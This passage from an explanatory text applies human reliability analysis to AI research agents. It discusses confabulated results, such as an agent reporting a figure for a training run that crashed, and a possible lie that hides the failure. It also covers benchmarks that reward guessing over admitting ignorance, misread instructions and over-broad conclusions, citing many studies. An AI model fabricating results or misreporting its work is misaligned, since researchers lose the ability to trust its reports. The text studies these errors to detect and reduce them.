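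2. The conditions that change the rate are known, and so is the size of their effect. This is difficult even for human workers. HRA methods use anywhere from one to fifty performance shaping factors, according to Boring, and there is no standard list. NRC guidance names fifteen that an analyst should consider at a minimum.

3. An analyst can grade the dependence between two actions by studying the situation. The choice of level matters a good deal: for the two checkers, moving from low to high dependence nearly quadruples the chance that both miss the error.

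4. Errors leave cues that allow someone to notice and correct them, such as an alarm or a valve in the wrong position. Many errors in a plant do, but not all. Kelly and Boring describe latent errors, which can sit unnoticed in a system long before an accident begins, and conclude that they contribute at least as much to accidents as the errors that set them off.

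## Confabulation by language models

When an operator forgets a valve, a colleague can find it in the wrong position, but an agent's omission may leave no such trace. Suppose the agent in the imaginary experiment trains the model with two of the three seeds and measures false-answer rates of 21.4 and 22.0 percent. The third training run crashes and the agent never restarts it, yet the agent reports 21.8 percent for the third seed in its write-up.

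That figure is a confabulation, meaning fluent, specific content that no source, calculation or observation supports. Invented citations and quotations are other examples. A confabulation can happen to be correct. If the researcher later ran the third seed and got exactly 21.8 percent, the agent's figure would still be a confabulation, because the agent had no basis for it.

### Related terms and related errors

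The term "confabulation" comes from medicine. When asked about a period they can't remember, some people with severe memory loss, for example in Korsakoff's syndrome, describe events that never happened. They believe what they say and don't intend to deceive. A language model also produces plausible content where knowledge is missing, but the term doesn't imply that the model has a damaged memory or believes anything.

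The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" more broadly. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the word for false content that a system presents confidently, which most people call hallucination. "Hallucination" has no settled definition either. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) reports a very broad definition from a lecture by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, which counts any false information that a language model outputs.

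In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that the broad category of "hallucination" combines errors with different causes. They reserve "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked the same question twice, a model may name the correct target of the drug sotorasib the first time and a different one the second.

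An invented figure that happens to be right isn't a model error under any of these definitions. The definitions suit benchmarks, where the graders have the answers. But a researcher who has delegated an experiment to an agent doesn't have the answer, and can only check whether the agent had a basis for its figure.

Other errors can look the same as confabulation in the write-up. If the agent ran the third seed, measured 28.1 percent and typed 21.8, it made a copying error, which is a slip. If it reports a software library's default setting that has changed since the training data were collected, it relies on an outdated belief that a source once supported. If it registered that the run had failed and entered a number to hide this, it lied, and knowingly faking results is closer to a violation. Claiming too much from the two real measurements is also a different error, because the evidence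 exists.

The experiment's logs can help distinguish between some of these cases. A third result of 28.1 percent in the logs suggests a copying error. If there is no third result, the figure is either a confabulation or a lie, and the missing result alone is not enough to tell which.

### The statistical pressure toward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confabulation to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the probabilities of different pieces of text from a very large collection. They assume, generously, that the collection contains no errors. A model could then avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating training documents word for word, but it would not match the distribution of the language as a whole, which is the aim of pretraining.

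To show that a model which does match it will make errors, Kalai and colleagues turn writing into a yes-or-no problem. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The language model serves as the classifier. If it gives a statement a probability above 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of plausible errors, the statement counts as valid. They then prove that

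generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. For a birthday, it is tiny compared with E, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of probability the model assigns to statements above the cutoff and the share the training distribution assigns them. If δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's fit to the training text, so pretraining tends to make it small. When both terms are small, a model that can't tell valid statements from errors must also generate errors.

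No pattern in the data predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model can learn it only if it appears in the training data. To estimate how many such facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items appearing exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, then about 20 percent of further birthday facts would concern people whose birthdays are not in that data. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for these people about as often as the text does, but it can only guess the dates. It should therefore be wrong on at least about 20 percent of birthday facts.

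The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With at least 99 percent probability over the random facts and training examples,

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s at 0.20, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound is 18 percent for 100 million examples but under 8 percent for one million. The simple 20 percent rule is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

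The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since texts mention them over and over, but it doesn't explain invented references. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), points out that models have often invented references, even though real publications usually appear in many places, such as journals and authors' web pages. It suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A researcher therefore can't assume that an agent's citations are real just because the literature is well known.

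According to *Innovation* (2026), this theorem extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 analysis is more flexible because it lets the analyst decide which plausible statements count as errors.

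The third seed's result is not in the training data, so the agent can learn it only by running the experiment. The theorem gives no error rate for this case because it describes a model straight after pretraining, not an agent with tools. It also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable in finished systems. Kalai and colleagues mention a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the more general point that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

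### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. They compare the model to a student in an exam who bluffs when unsure. If a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then

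expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or abstaining, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is above L ÷ (1 + L).

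| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which a guess pays | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Training agents on experiments like the imaginary one would create the same incentive. Suppose a grader gives a point for a third rate close to the true value and nothing for "run failed". An agent with results of 21.4 and 22.0 percent has a good chance of earning the point by reporting 21.8. If the grader only checks that the table has three entries, the agent is certain to earn it.

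Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an honest refusal could still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, gives the same score to a wrong repair and an admission of uncertainty.

A 2026 comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows that scoring by accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates. The older model, o4-mini, was correct on 20.6 percent of the questions and wrong on 76.8 percent. GPT-5-mini was correct on only 16.0 percent but wrong on only 20.8 percent, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Although o4-mini has the higher accuracy, with a penalty of one point for each error it scores −56 per hundred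 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's. In HRA terms, the wording of the instruction was a strong performance shaping factor. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. Their experiments show that current scoring can favor the model that makes more errors, but not how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from this incentive or how much would disappear if the main benchmarks changed.

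### Error rates without sources

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also put the SimpleQA questions to four larger models, which had to answer from training alone. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from two scores the researchers report, accuracy and accuracy minus errors, so rounding may shift them by about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | No answer | Wrong, of answers given |
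|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Whether errors are measured as a share of all questions or only of those answered matters most for Claude Opus 4.5. It was wrong on about as many questions as Gemini 3 Pro but answered far fewer, so a larger share of its answers were wrong. All four models also remained overconfident when the instructions specified stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. Each scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

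These models date from 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The website Live in the Future, citing the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-5.5 had 57 percent accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge benchmark and a hallucination rate of nearly 90 percent. The accuracy covers all questions, but the hallucination rate covers only the 43 percent that the model failed to answer correctly. The model therefore hallucinated on about 39 percent of all questions.

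Researchers can assess longer answers by counting individual claims. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims of small open-weight models against the web. For Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models in the study, 75 percent of claims were supported on one set of questions but only 37 percent on another, which covered topics from real conversations with chatbots. On the first set, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11 percent at the start of a response to about 28 percent at the end. A single rate for the model would hide these differences between question sets and within responses.

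None of these figures is a human error probability for an agent that can search, read files and run code. Access to sources can change the rate a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that accompanied their test questions because models given the passages made too few errors for a useful study of confabulation. But a passage only helps if it contains the answer, and no document contains the result of a crashed run. For cases like the third seed, the relevant rate would be the number of invented measurements divided by the number of times a required measurement was missing. Dividing by all measurements would make the agent look safer only because most of its runs succeeded.

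### Semantic entropy and what it misses

If an answer is arbitrary, asking again may expose it. Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into a detection method called semantic entropy. They have the model answer the same question ten times, then group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability, P, and

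semantic entropy = −Σ P × ln P

If all ten answers agree, the result is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value means the model is probably guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treats different wordings as different answers. For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 factual claims, and turned each claim into questions that they could ask again. Semantic entropy also beat the alternatives on these claims. The main tests used models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2, so the exact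 scores may not apply to current ones.

The method can raise false alarms. In one example, some answers gave the exact launch date of a television service and others gave only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, although both were right.

Errors that a model repeats every time are a more serious problem, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for them. Such errors are not rare. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), LLaMA3-8B gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on one question set. *HACK* (2025) also reports high-certainty hallucinations, which became more common when the researchers reduced sampling randomness.

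A fabrication can also make the next one harder to detect. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for fabricated claims that directly followed another fabrication than for the first in a series, and these later fabrications were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. Once a false claim is in the text, the model continues from it, and the continuation can look certain. The evidence comes from four models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the much larger models that do research.

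Semantic entropy could miss the invented figure for the third seed because the agent may repeat the same answer. An agent that fills the gap with the average of the first two results will give 21.7 percent every time. An agent that has already written 21.8 in its notes will probably repeat it when asked again. In both cases, searching the logs for a third training run would expose the invention, however consistent the answers are. Repeated questioning is more useful when no such record exists, for example when a model answers from memory.

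Kalai and colleagues tried a less demanding check on the four models in the table. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of all questions for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 30 to 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of correct answers also fell for every model, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who competes on accuracy might not adopt the check.

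### A reliability analysis by Claude Opus 4.1

Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested a language model on human reliability analysis. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 no plant data or procedures and had it write two accident scenarios in which a reactor's steam generator tube breaks, one straightforward and one with further equipment failures and a smaller crew. The model then analyzed both with IDHEAS-ECA, one of the NRC's newer methods, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

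Much of the engineering was sound. The scenarios were technically coherent, the procedures followed a standard industry format, and the operators' time limits varied sensibly with the size of the leak. The model correctly described how a stuck-open valve would appear to operators in the control room and identified the critical human actions. The experts judged its six human failure events "not incorrect", although the events were too finely divided for the method.

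The analysis looked better supported than it was. In the clearest confabulation in the test, the model named "dominant failure modes", which an analyst can establish only by calculating how much each one contributes to the error probability. The model had calculated no probabilities. Two pressure settings in the scenarios may also have come from different plant designs. The model had to make up details for an imaginary plant, so this was not an error in itself, but an analyst would have no basis for using the settings for a real plant.

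The model also made other kinds of error. It omitted the operational narrative, the timeline and the task analysis. It used "teamwork" where the method requires "interteam coordination", and it rated some conditions as positive influences, although the method has no such rating. The experts attributed some of these faults to confusion with other HRA methods. Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded that the model could help with scenarios and preliminary analysis, but that its output was unsuitable for safety-critical use. They examined only one analysis, so the test cannot show how often each kind of error occurs.

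In a follow-up, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) warns that a model may invent plant details or assume that a procedure contains a step the model has never seen. Giving the model the right documents doesn't prevent this, because it can still combine them with assumptions or use them at the wrong stage. He proposes that an agent complete small structured forms, giving each claim a source or the status "unsupported", and stop the analysis when evidence is missing. He would test such an agent on cases that lack a necessary document, where the agent should report the gap.

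Hildebrandt hasn't yet measured whether the forms work. The idea is sensible, though, because admitting ignorance becomes a valid way to complete the task. The researcher in the imaginary experiment could do the same by requiring a log file for every rate and accepting "not run" as an entry.

### The nearest human error

Among the standard categories of human error, a lapse is closest to confabulation, because something the plan required is missing. But a person who forgets the third training run leaves an empty row in the table, while the agent fills it with a plausible number. Under THERP, skipping the run is an error of omission, and reporting an invented number for it is an error of commission that hides the omission. A slip, such as typing 50 for 500, is less similar, because it departs from a correct plan without leaving a gap to fill.

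James Reason attributes most human errors to falling back on familiar responses. This offers a partial explanation of confabulation, since a language model seems to do something similar when it completes a results table with a typical-looking number. But an arbitrary fact has no habitual answer, so the model may produce a different one each time, and its errors lack the regularity of human ones.

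Kalai's bluffing student is perhaps a better comparison, but the student knows that the answer is a guess. An operator who writes down a meter reading without looking at the meter also knows this, so HRA would treat the act as a violation rather than a misreading. It is unclear what would correspond to knowing in a model. Farquhar and colleagues take the success of semantic entropy as evidence that models contain more information about their own uncertainty than their answers show, and a single confident figure in a write-up includes none of that information.

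## Misreading what the task asks for

Requiring a log file for every rate would expose an invented measurement, but not a real measurement of the wrong thing. Suppose the questions in the imaginary experiment are split into three parts. The agent trains the model on one part, uses a second, the validation split, to choose between training settings, and leaves the third untouched. The researcher asked for a test on "held-out questions", meaning the untouched ones, but the agent takes the phrase to mean the validation split. It runs all three seeds on 500 validation questions, excludes the outdated ones and accurately reports what it measured.

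The result is misleading because the agent chose its settings by their scores on those same questions. Suppose it compared 20 settings, each of which actually gives false answers 22 percent of the time. With 500 questions, the standard error of a measured rate is about 1.9 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 18.5 percent, almost two standard errors below the true rate. If the original model's rate is also 22 percent, a method that does nothing will seem to remove about one false answer in six. This assumes that chance affects each setting separately. In practice the bias would be smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same questions and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

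Specification misreading occurs when an agent misunderstands its instructions and competently does a different task. It is hard to find afterwards because each later step is correct for that different task. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aegis* that giving a failed run a single label, such as "incorrect information retrieval", can hide a misunderstood task.

### Four causes of the same error

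If the instruction named the file of untouched questions and the agent still used the validation split, it misread a clear instruction. In Reason's scheme this is usually a mistake, because the agent acted as it planned but its plan was for the wrong task.

The researcher's instruction described the 500 questions only as held out and not used in training, which was also true of the validation split. The agent therefore had two reasonable readings, and it chose one without mentioning the other. A person who did this would also have made a mistake, but Swain and Guttmann would look first at the instruction's wording, since they expect most errors to come from the design of the work.

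The agent may instead have understood the instruction and later lost track of it, which in a person would be a lapse. It writes in its first notes that it will test on the untouched questions, but after hours of tuning, it creates a scoring script that reads the validation file, as all its earlier scripts did.

Finally, the instruction itself may be wrong. If the researcher saved the validation questions under the name "test", an agent that uses that file has done what it was told. An agent that a grader fails because the answer key is wrong has also done what it was told. In HRA terms, the researcher's or grader's slip would be a latent error.

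### Whether agents notice missing information

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for the solutions. They had GPT-4o shorten each problem description, leaving out details such as error messages and code. An agent then received either the full or the shortened description and could ask questions of a simulated user, a second model that had the full version. The researchers told the agent in a neutral prompt that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong prompt that asking was critical to success.

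In the table, "missed" is the share of shortened descriptions for which the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the share of full descriptions for which it asked at least one.

| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
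| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The "missed" columns have the form of a human error probability, but they mean little without the other two. Llama 3.1 has the lowest miss rate under the strong prompt only because it responds to nearly every description with a question. Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished complete from incomplete descriptions with much accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's highest accuracy was 89 percent, under the strong prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was 84 percent, under a third prompt of medium strength. Under the neutral prompt, even Claude Sonnet 4 missed almost half of the incomplete descriptions. The strong prompt cut its misses by more than half but tripled those of Deepseek-v2, so an analyst couldn't use one multiplier for prompt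 wording across all models.

The test was also fairly easy, because the shortened descriptions had less technical detail than the vague reports real users write, which should have made the gaps more obvious. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, but they say agents that fail to engage early rarely recover.

These models are now old, and newer ones differ in how readily they ask clarifying questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from long tasks, and reports that GPT-5.2 asks too often and Gemini models too rarely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model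 asked in more than 5 percent.

The way developers test agents may be part of the reason. According to *ClarEval* (2026), the usual programming benchmarks encourage an agent to guess what the user wants, because they score only whether the code passes. Kalai and colleagues made the same complaint about tests of factual questions. *ClarEval* removes goals or premises from programming problems, or replaces clear terms with ambiguous ones. "Held-out" would count as an ambiguous term, and ambiguous terms may be the hardest of these problems to notice, since an instruction that contains one doesn't look incomplete.

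### What asking achieves

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, every model solved more of the problems with shortened descriptions, up to 74 percent more than without questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate on the full descriptions, compared with 59 percent for Deepseek-v2 and 54 percent for Llama 3.1. But the simulated user was unusually helpful, because it could also tell the agent which files needed changes.

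The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Extra questions take up the time of the researcher who has to answer them, and some tests now account for this. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench penalizes both needless questions and failures to ask.

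Left to themselves, agents often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24 percent of the 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53 percent concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Even asking about a missing requirement often failed to help. On information tasks, the agent then met the requirement in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61 percent when the original request had stated it. On tasks that called for an action, the agent met it in 14 of 20 cases after asking.

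Some of the failures came from the simulated users, because 9 percent of their answers contradicted the task. Attempts with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. Agents also tend to ask on harder tasks, so a low success rate after a question doesn't show that the question did harm. The two studies are consistent if asking helps a good deal when the question is about the missing information and the answer is reliable, but unprompted agents seldom meet both conditions.

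### Instructions lost in long runs

An agent's instructions, commands and results accumulate in its context, the text that the model reads before it produces the next step. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SABER* that as the context grows, agents make errors more often, drift from their role and act on outdated constraints. They attribute this partly to a known weakness of language models, which use material in the middle of a long text less effectively.

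This differs from human forgetting because the instruction to use the untouched questions may still be in the context, word for word, when the agent writes a script that ignores it. Other systems shorten old parts of the context to save space, which may remove the instruction.

Cuadron and colleagues tested a remedy on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. Just before the agent changed anything in the company's database, a second model inserted a short reminder of the relevant rules. The success rate of the model Qwen3-Thinking rose from 58.0 to 68.0 percent on a corrected version of the airline tasks and from 66.9 to 80.8 percent on the shop tasks. The agent had already received these rules, so the large gains suggest that it had stopped applying some of them. But a short summary is easier to understand than a long policy, so the reminder may also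 have prevented some misreadings.

There is more evidence that agents do badly on long tasks than that they drop instructions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents' performance collapsed in all four domains it studied once tasks grew beyond a moderate length. But a longer task offers more chances for every kind of error. An agent with a constant 1 percent chance of a fatal error at each step would fail 63 percent of 100-step tasks, even if it never forgot anything. To measure lapses, a researcher would need to give the same instruction early in some runs and late in others, and compare how often the agent follows it.

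### Faulty instructions and answer keys

In one task from a later version of τ-bench, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent finds two others, at $402 and $306, and answers $708. The answer key gives $1,628 because it includes reservations the customer wanted to cancel. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses this case to show how a correct run can count as a failure. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that the agent had misunderstood the question.

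Cuadron and colleagues checked τ-bench by hand and corrected 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys broke the airline's policy, for instance by giving a $150 certificate to a passenger whose flight was late but who didn't change or cancel the booking. Others accepted only one of several valid answers, as when a customer wants the second-cheapest option and two pairs of flights qualify. They also found that 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, but the answer key accepts only one.

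They estimate that these faults capped airline scores at roughly 70 percent, so an agent that misread nothing would still have failed about 30 percent of the tasks. The failure rates below come from their scores without safeguards, before and after the corrections.

| Model | Failed, original tasks | Failed, corrected tasks | Share of failures that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 21.1% | 61% |
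| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.7% | 27.9% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 50.7% | 41.5% | 18% |

GPT-5 had the highest failure rate of the three models on the original tasks and the lowest on the corrected ones. Fairer grading explains only part of this change, because the corrected version also gives fuller instructions, which makes the tasks easier. The failures also include errors other than misreading. Even so, an estimate based on the original scores of how often GPT-5 misunderstands customers would have reflected the benchmark's faults more than the model's.

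Wrong answer keys also distort measurements of confidence. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence matched their success better on the 26 tasks without known faults than on the full set.

Auditors disagree on what counts as a fault. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for policy clauses with more than one defensible reading and found that they affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. One is the clause on certificates for late flights. Cuadron and colleagues consider an answer key plainly wrong if it ignores the condition about changing or canceling, while Cao considers this one of two possible readings. τ³-bench, a later revision, changed 29 of the tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. The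 share of airline tasks judged faulty ranges from 14 percent, when auditors count only disputed policy clauses, to 62 percent, when they count every instruction that lacks detail.

Cao also found that models resolve the same ambiguity differently. The policy lets customers with the cheapest tickets upgrade, and lets customers with better tickets change flights, but doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade in order to change flights. Of the three models Cao tested, GPT-5 tried such workarounds most often and Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most cautious. GPT-5 succeeded in 32 percent of its runs on the seven affected tasks and 65 percent of its runs on the others, while the other two models scored only about five percentage points lower on the affected tasks. The exact gaps are uncertain because each model had only 28 runs on those tasks, but a model's score clearly depends in part on whether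 its reading of the policy matches the grader's.

A supervisor who wants to count misreadings must therefore examine the instruction as well as the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a usable rule that attributes a failed run to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably did what the user asked, and failed mainly because the specification or answer key was faulty.

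### Read-back, written procedures and questions

People who work with spoken instructions often use read-back, in which the listener repeats the instruction and the speaker corrects any difference. Pilots do this with air traffic controllers. The agent in the experiment could do the same, replying that it will test the model on the 500 held-out questions with three seeds and leave out those with outdated answer keys. The researcher would find nothing to correct, because the reply fits both readings of the instruction.

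Read-back between people has this weakness too, since it is better at catching a misheard number than a misunderstood word. The problem is worse with a language model, which is good at producing fluent restatements but whose next action may not follow from what it wrote. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw this in Qwen 3 Coder, which acknowledged a user's answer about where the relevant files were and then searched the code for them again. *SWE-Clar* (2026) can measure this gap between what agents write and what they do, because it has them answer questions about the requirements of 100 software projects and then write the software. Researchers can then compare each answer with the test of the same requirement.

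Read-back is more useful when it describes the action instead of the task. In another of Cuadron and colleagues' safeguards, a second model describes each proposed database change and its intended effects in plain words, and the agent waits for the customer to confirm. Such changes make up only 14 to 18 percent of an agent's steps, so the customer isn't interrupted often. Confirmation raised Qwen3-Thinking's success from 58.0 to 68.7 percent on the corrected airline tasks, about as much as the reminders did, and the two together raised it to 78.7 percent. GPT-5, which started at 78.9 percent, gained only three points from the full set of safeguards. The customers were simulated and had a definite goal to compare with each proposal, whereas a busy researcher might approve without reading.

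This safeguard would not have caught the misreading of "held-out", because opening the validation file changes nothing. Cuadron and colleagues checked only changes because in their data changes decided success. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 percent, compared with 19 percent for other actions. But τ-bench grades the final state of the database, so wrong changes were almost bound to matter most. In an experiment, which file the agent reads can decide the result, so the researcher would have to confirm that choice as well.

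Written procedures help with dropped instructions, as the reminders show, but they don't settle what an instruction means. The airline policy in τ-bench is a written procedure. Cao notes that human employees can fill the gaps in such a text from experience or by asking a supervisor, and that the agents in the test had no such experience and no supervisor to ask. The developers of the revised τ³-bench tried to fix such problems in a poor way, by changing individual tasks and leaving the policy alone. The same clause now allows a customer to upgrade in order to change flights in one task and forbids it in another.

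A colleague can catch a misreading by asking the agent a question that it can't answer by repeating the instruction. If asked "Did you use held-out questions?", the agent may simply say yes. If the colleague asks which file the scoring script read and which earlier scripts also read it, they can check the answer against the logs. This can work even when the agent doesn't notice the ambiguity, and the experiments suggest it often won't.

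The most dependable remedy may be to enforce rules in software, which doesn't rely on how the agent reads them. Cao found two ambiguous rules in τ-bench's shop policy, but neither affected any task, because the shop's software rejects any action that would depend on the disputed reading. For example, when an agent modifies an order, the order's status changes and the software blocks further edits. The researcher could likewise store the untouched questions where only the scoring program can read them, and have that program reject every other file.

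## Stating conclusions more broadly than the evidence allows

Suppose the researcher locks the test questions away this way and the experiment goes as planned. The agent trains with all three seeds, leaves out the outdated questions and chooses a suitable statistical test. The original model gives false answers to 26 percent of the questions and the fine-tuned versions to 22 percent on average, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The agent reports both figures correctly but opens its summary with the sentence "The method makes language models more truthful."

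That sentence is an unsupported generalization, a conclusion stated more broadly or more confidently than the evidence allows. It differs from a confabulation because it is based on real measurements, and from a misread specification because it comes from the task the researcher set. The researcher can trace both percentages to the logs and still believe something that nobody has tested.

A conclusion can exceed its evidence in at least four respects:

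| Respect | What the experiment supports | What the agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| Population | One model gave fewer false answers | Language models give fewer false answers |
| Conditions | It did so on one set of 500 questions | It is more truthful |
| Causal strength | It did so after training on the chosen examples | The choice of examples made it more truthful |
| Certainty | Three training runs point to a gain | The method is proven to work |

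The causal claim goes too far because any further training might have had the same effect. To rule this out, the agent would need to train another copy of the model on random examples. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-point scale for such claims, which researchers use to detect exaggeration in science news. A text that states no relationship scores 0, "X is associated with Y" scores 1, and "X might cause Y under circumstance Z" scores 2. A writer who moves up the scale without new evidence is exaggerating.

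Leaving out a qualifier is often enough to make a conclusion too broad. In an example from *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the use of digital advisory tools rose 12 percent among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A summary that reports only a 12 percent rise in digital advisory adoption has the right number, but the number seems to apply to all clients everywhere.

The three seeds in the experiment repeat the training of a single model, so they don't help with the first row of the table. A method that helps only half of all models would pass a test on one randomly chosen model half the time, but it would pass on five out of five only about 3 percent of the time. Testing four more models would therefore give the researcher much more evidence about language models in general than running four more seeds.

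### Summaries of scientific papers

The largest set of measurements comes from summarizing scientific texts, a simpler task than research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including DeepSeek and several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

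Two coders counted a text as generalized if its stated results had at least one of three features. The first was a generic, a sentence about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was the present tense, since "lowered the risk" describes the patients in a study while "lowers the risk" extends the claim to everyone else. The third was a recommendation. A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

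Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives the share of their summaries that contained one, first after a plain request and then after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
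|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
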